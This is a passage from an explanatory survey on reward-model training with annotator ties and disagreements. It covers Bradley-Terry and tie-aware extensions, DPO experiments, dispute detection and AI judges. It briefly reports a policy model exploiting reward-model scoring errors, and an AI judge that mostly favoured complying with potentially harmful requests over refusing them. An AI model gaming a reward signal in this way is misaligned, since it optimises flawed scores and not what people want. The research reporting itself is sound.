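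Cheng and colleagues describe another way to do both. Annotators label a sample alone, discuss their disagreements and label it again until they agree well enough. They repeat this with new samples until they reach the required agreement on one at the first attempt. First-attempt agreement is a much better test of whether they have learned a shared standard than agreement on a relabelled sample, where they can remember what they decided. It may still be slightly too high, since a group that keeps trying new samples could eventually pass by luck.

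People who had developed guidelines this way agreed with one another more than crowd workers who had only the written version, with kappa scores 0.1 to 0.4 higher. The crowd workers may have been less careful or less knowledgeable, but the written guidelines may also have left out some of what the first group learned in discussion.

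## What training does with ties and disputed labels

Suppose four people compare responses A and B. Two prefer A, one records a tie, and one prefers B. A developer has to decide what to do with the four labels before training a reward model on this pair.

According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the standard choice is a majority vote, which records only that A is better, although A has just a plurality here, with two of the four labels. The developer could also drop the tie and keep the other three labels, or keep all four and count the tie as half a vote for each response. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes this half-vote treatment in chatbot rankings. The remaining choice is to discard the pair because people disagreed about it.

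What a reward model learns in each case depends on the Bradley-Terry model, whose formula needs only the gap between the two scores, r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

The probability that B wins is one minus the probability that A wins, so a tie has a probability of zero. Equal scores mean that each response wins half the time, which describes people who pick at random but not people who say they see no difference.

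The table shows which gap between the scores would fit the labels best if this pair were the only training data.

| Treatment | Labels used | Chance that A wins | Gap between scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | 100% | No limit |
| Drop the tie | A, A, B | 66.7% | 0.69 |
| Keep every label | A, A, B and half a vote each | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| Discard the pair | None | Nothing learned | Nothing learned |

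In practice, the other pairs in the dataset keep the first gap finite. But a majority label pushes the scores apart as strongly as it would if all four people had preferred A.

Keeping every label still loses information if a tie counts as half a vote for each response. Two votes for A, one for B and one tie come to 2.5 votes against 1.5, and so do one vote for A and three ties. The model therefore gets the same target for a pair that people disagree about as for one that most of them consider equal.

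Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared majority votes with these vote shares. They discarded pairs with a share of exactly 50%, whether from four ties or an even split. They then tested the reward models on the benchmarks RewardBench and PPE-P.

| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
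| MultiPref | Majority vote | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| MultiPref | Vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority vote | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |
| HelpSteer3 | Vote shares | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |

Neither treatment is always more accurate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what people chose, so lower is better. A model that always predicted 50% would score 0.25, and both majority-vote models were overconfident enough to do worse.

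Vote shares also gave better results when the MultiPref reward models were used to train a language model. With the majority-vote reward model, response quality soon fell because the language model had learned to exploit errors in the scoring. Another reward model measured that quality, so the result doesn't show which responses people would have preferred.

### Giving ties a probability

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to handle ties decades ago. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the two best-known versions.

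Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that people can't perceive very small differences, so a judge records a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. This is the same idea as the model of a cautious annotator, with a slightly different distribution of errors. It gives

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + \theta\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

with the same formula for B when r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> change places. The rest of the probability goes to a tie. The threshold is ln θ, so θ = 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model and a larger θ gives more ties. A leniency rule would raise θ. If θ is 3 and A's score is higher by 1, A wins 47.5% of the time, B wins 10.9% and the rest are ties.

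Davidson proposed in 1970 that the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + 2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + 2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}$$

Setting ν = 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model. With ν = 1 and the same gap of 1, A wins 38.7% of comparisons, B wins 14.3% and 47.0% are ties.

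| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 73.1% | 0% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 81.3% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% | 73.1% |

The last column shows how the two extensions differ. In Davidson's model, allowing ties leaves the odds between A and B unchanged. In the Rao-Kupper model, the threshold turns a larger share of mistaken choices than of correct ones into ties, so the remaining choices favour the better response more strongly. The Rao-Kupper model therefore seems closer to what a leniency rule is supposed to do.

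With either extension, a tie label pulls the two scores closer together. For the four labels at the start of this section, the best-fitting gap between the scores is 0.78 under Rao-Kupper and 1.02 under Davidson, compared with 0.51 when ties count as half votes. The gaps are larger because both models predict many ties even when A is better.

Neither extension can distinguish a disputed pair from a tied one, because both give a gap of zero to a pair with four tie votes and to a pair with two votes for each response.

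### Experiments with ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) show in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that if annotators who see a tie have to choose a side and do so at random, the Bradley-Terry model underestimates how much better one response is. A true score gap of 1 becomes 0.77 when θ, which is higher when ties are more common, is 3, and 0.58 when θ is 5. The better response still gets the higher score.

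In a simulation with known scores, a reward model trained with the Rao-Kupper formula estimated the gaps between scores more accurately, and its advantage grew with θ. This isn't surprising, since the researchers had used the same formula to generate the labels.

Their other experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model, by making preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. A response's score is

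$$r = \beta \ln\frac{\text{its probability now}}{\text{its probability under the starting model}}$$

plus a term that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. With β = 0.1, a response that has become ten times as probable gains 0.23 points.

The researchers had no human-labelled ties, which they call the main limitation of their work. They used two language models to judge whether the responses in each pair from an existing dataset were equally good. With the same prompt, Llama 3 labelled 847 of the more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. They then trained models on mixtures of tied and untied pairs, using either ordinary DPO or a version with the Rao-Kupper formula.

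The tie-aware version won more of its comparisons with ordinary DPO as the share of ties increased, and did best when every pair was a tie. But every score is zero before training, so tied responses already have the equal scores that tie-aware training is meant to produce. Training on ties alone should therefore leave the model almost unchanged. The tie-aware version may have won more because treating ties as preferences harmed the ordinary DPO model than because its own model learned from ties.

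Chen and colleagues inferred ties from automatic scores. For translation, they had a model produce 32 translations of each sentence and used software to score each one against a reference translation. They treated the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tie. For summaries, they trained a model with DPO and treated the pair with the smallest gap for each prompt as a tie.

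Ordinary DPO still needed a winner in each tied pair. For translations, this was the one with the slightly higher score, and for summaries, it was the one the original dataset listed as the winner. Adding these pairs made the model's translations and summaries worse. When the Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO used the same pairs, they did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the starting model.

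The tie-aware models were also much better at recognising new ties. On unseen translations, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs identified 87.1% of clear pairs but only 33.1% of ties, while the Rao-Kupper version identified 74.5% of clear pairs and 71.7% of ties. The score gaps for tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2 under ordinary DPO, compared with 1.3 under the Rao-Kupper version. Ordinary DPO therefore often assigned a probability close to 100% that one of two equally good translations was better.

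These results help explain why some developers discard close pairs. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Llama 3, who trained with DPO only on pairs in which one response was clearly better. Discarding the other pairs seems reasonable with the ordinary formula, but it wastes labels that people were paid to produce.

### Ties that people recorded

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a tie-aware reward model on ties that people had recorded. Professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs of AI-generated videos, choosing A, B or a tie separately for visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matched its prompt. Three people judged each pair, and another reviewer settled any disagreement, so the final labels include ties but don't show where the annotators disagreed.

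The table compares an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with a Rao-Kupper one on new pairs. For the columns that include ties, the researchers counted small score gaps as ties and chose each model's cut-off to maximize its accuracy.

| Criterion | Ordinary, with ties | Tie-aware, with ties | Ordinary, without ties | Tie-aware, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 52.3% | 60.5% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
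| Motion quality | 59.4% | 64.6% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Match to the prompt | 53.1% | 53.6% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| Overall quality | 61.2% | 61.5% | 72.6% | 73.4% |

Modelling ties barely changed how often the reward model chose the right winner, but it made the model considerably better at recognising ties in visual and motion quality. Random scores were 59.1% accurate for motion when ties counted, presumably because the best cut-off labelled every pair a tie, so the model without tie modelling had learned almost nothing about which motion differences people would notice.

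The best evidence that human-labelled ties are useful in training comes from comparisons of videos. People may record ties between videos for different reasons than between answers about medicine.

The choice of θ also needs more attention. Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good responses tie half the time, which gives θ = 3. Both of the other studies used 5, which implies that such responses tie two-thirds of the time, as did *Reward Lightning* (2026), a more recent paper on video. The right value surely depends on the guideline. HREF's strict instructions left only 4.9% of labels as ties, so its data would presumably need a much smaller θ than data from annotators with a leniency rule.

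### Reward models score disputed pairs like agreed ones

People disagree for many reasons besides error, including taste and unclear prompts, so a reward model would be more useful if it showed when a preference is disputed. To test whether ordinary reward models do this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority label or every annotator's label, and evaluated them on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

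A model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings predicted each response's score on a five-point scale. Its predictions for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on which was better and 1.22 points when they disagreed. When some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the average difference was 1.34 points, slightly more than for disagreements overall.

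Training on every label made the Bradley-Terry models less confident in general but no better at identifying disputes. On MultiPref, the average probability they gave to the response they scored higher fell from 79% to 67% for agreed preferences and from 66% to 58% for agreed ties.

The researchers then built reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. The main version describes this range with a mean and a variance. A difference of up to 0.5 between two responses' scores counts as a tie, a difference of up to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one.

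This can separate the two cases that the tie models confuse. If the difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts 90% ties. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, it predicts 20% ties and 45% significant preferences, split equally between A and B.

The table shows how often each kind of model agreed with annotators' preferences and how well it identified strong disputes, measured by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen strongly disputed pair gets a higher dispute score than a randomly chosen pair that isn't strongly disputed, so random guessing would score 0.5. For ordinary models, a smaller gap between the two responses' scores counted as a sign of dispute.

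| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority label | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, without ties or strength | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
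| Chance of each rating from 1 to 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing at finding disputes. The model that learned from ties and strength of preference did better without losing accuracy, but its score of 0.615 is still modest. A developer who used it to remove disputed pairs would also remove many undisputed ones and miss many disputed ones.

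Detecting disagreement seems difficult on other tasks too. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) examined models that detect sexist comments in Arabic. Models trained on the spread of annotators' labels ranked contested comments only slightly above unanimous ones, and beat a simple method based on word frequencies by 0.01 to 0.08 in AUROC.

Fang and colleagues prove that choices between A and B can't determine both the mean and the variance of each score. If the difference between two scores has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, A wins 84% of the time. If both numbers double, A still wins 84% of the time. Tie labels help tell these cases apart, since under the cut-offs above the first would produce 24% ties and the second 12%.

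Fang and colleagues addressed the problem by adding two yes-or-no labels to each response, one for whether it meets a low standard of quality and one for a high standard. With labels from a DeepSeek model, training on MultiPref this way raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 80.4% but lowered it on PPE-P from 59.3% to 58.2%. Some of the gain may come from the DeepSeek model's existing ability to judge quality. Annotators could provide the same information by marking each response as good, acceptable or bad.

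### AI judges also pick a winner

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when a language model judged the pairs. On MultiPref, the model picked a winner about as often in disputed pairs (73.8%) as in agreed ones (73.1%), but in only 42.6% of pairs that most annotators had called a tie. It could therefore detect many ties but not disputes. On HelpSteer2, the difference between disputed and agreed pairs was larger, at 57.3% and 64.6%.

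A judge can reasonably name a winner when people disagree, for example by choosing A when three of four people prefer it. The verdicts become misleading when the judge consistently favors the same side of a dispute. In disputed MultiPref pairs where one response complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A model deliberately trained to be more cautious would lose most of these comparisons.

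The researchers recommend removing disputed prompts from general benchmarks. This would make the scores fairer, but they would no longer measure how a model handles requests that divide people. Reporting scores on those prompts separately might be better.

### What annotators should record

For training, the most important change to a guideline like DONKII's would be to add separate labels for "tie" and "unsure". A tie label trains a reward model to give two responses equal scores. That is right for two correct lists of synonyms, but wrong when one response contains a false statement that the annotator couldn't check. Training should treat "unsure" as a missing label. If the tie in the example with four labels meant "unsure", dropping it would raise the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap from 0.51 to 0.69.

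Annotators should also record how strong each preference is. Of the two mean-and-variance models in the table, the one that ignored ties and preference strength was much less accurate. This suggests that the information matters, but the models also differed in other ways, including whether they assumed that the scores of similar responses vary together, so ties and strength may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

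Finally, whoever publishes the dataset should include every annotator's label. A developer can compute a majority vote, a vote share or a spread of scores from "A, A, tie, B", but can't recover those four labels from "A" or "62.5%" alone. An anonymous code for each annotator would also help, because people use ties at such different rates that a single θ is unlikely to suit everyone.
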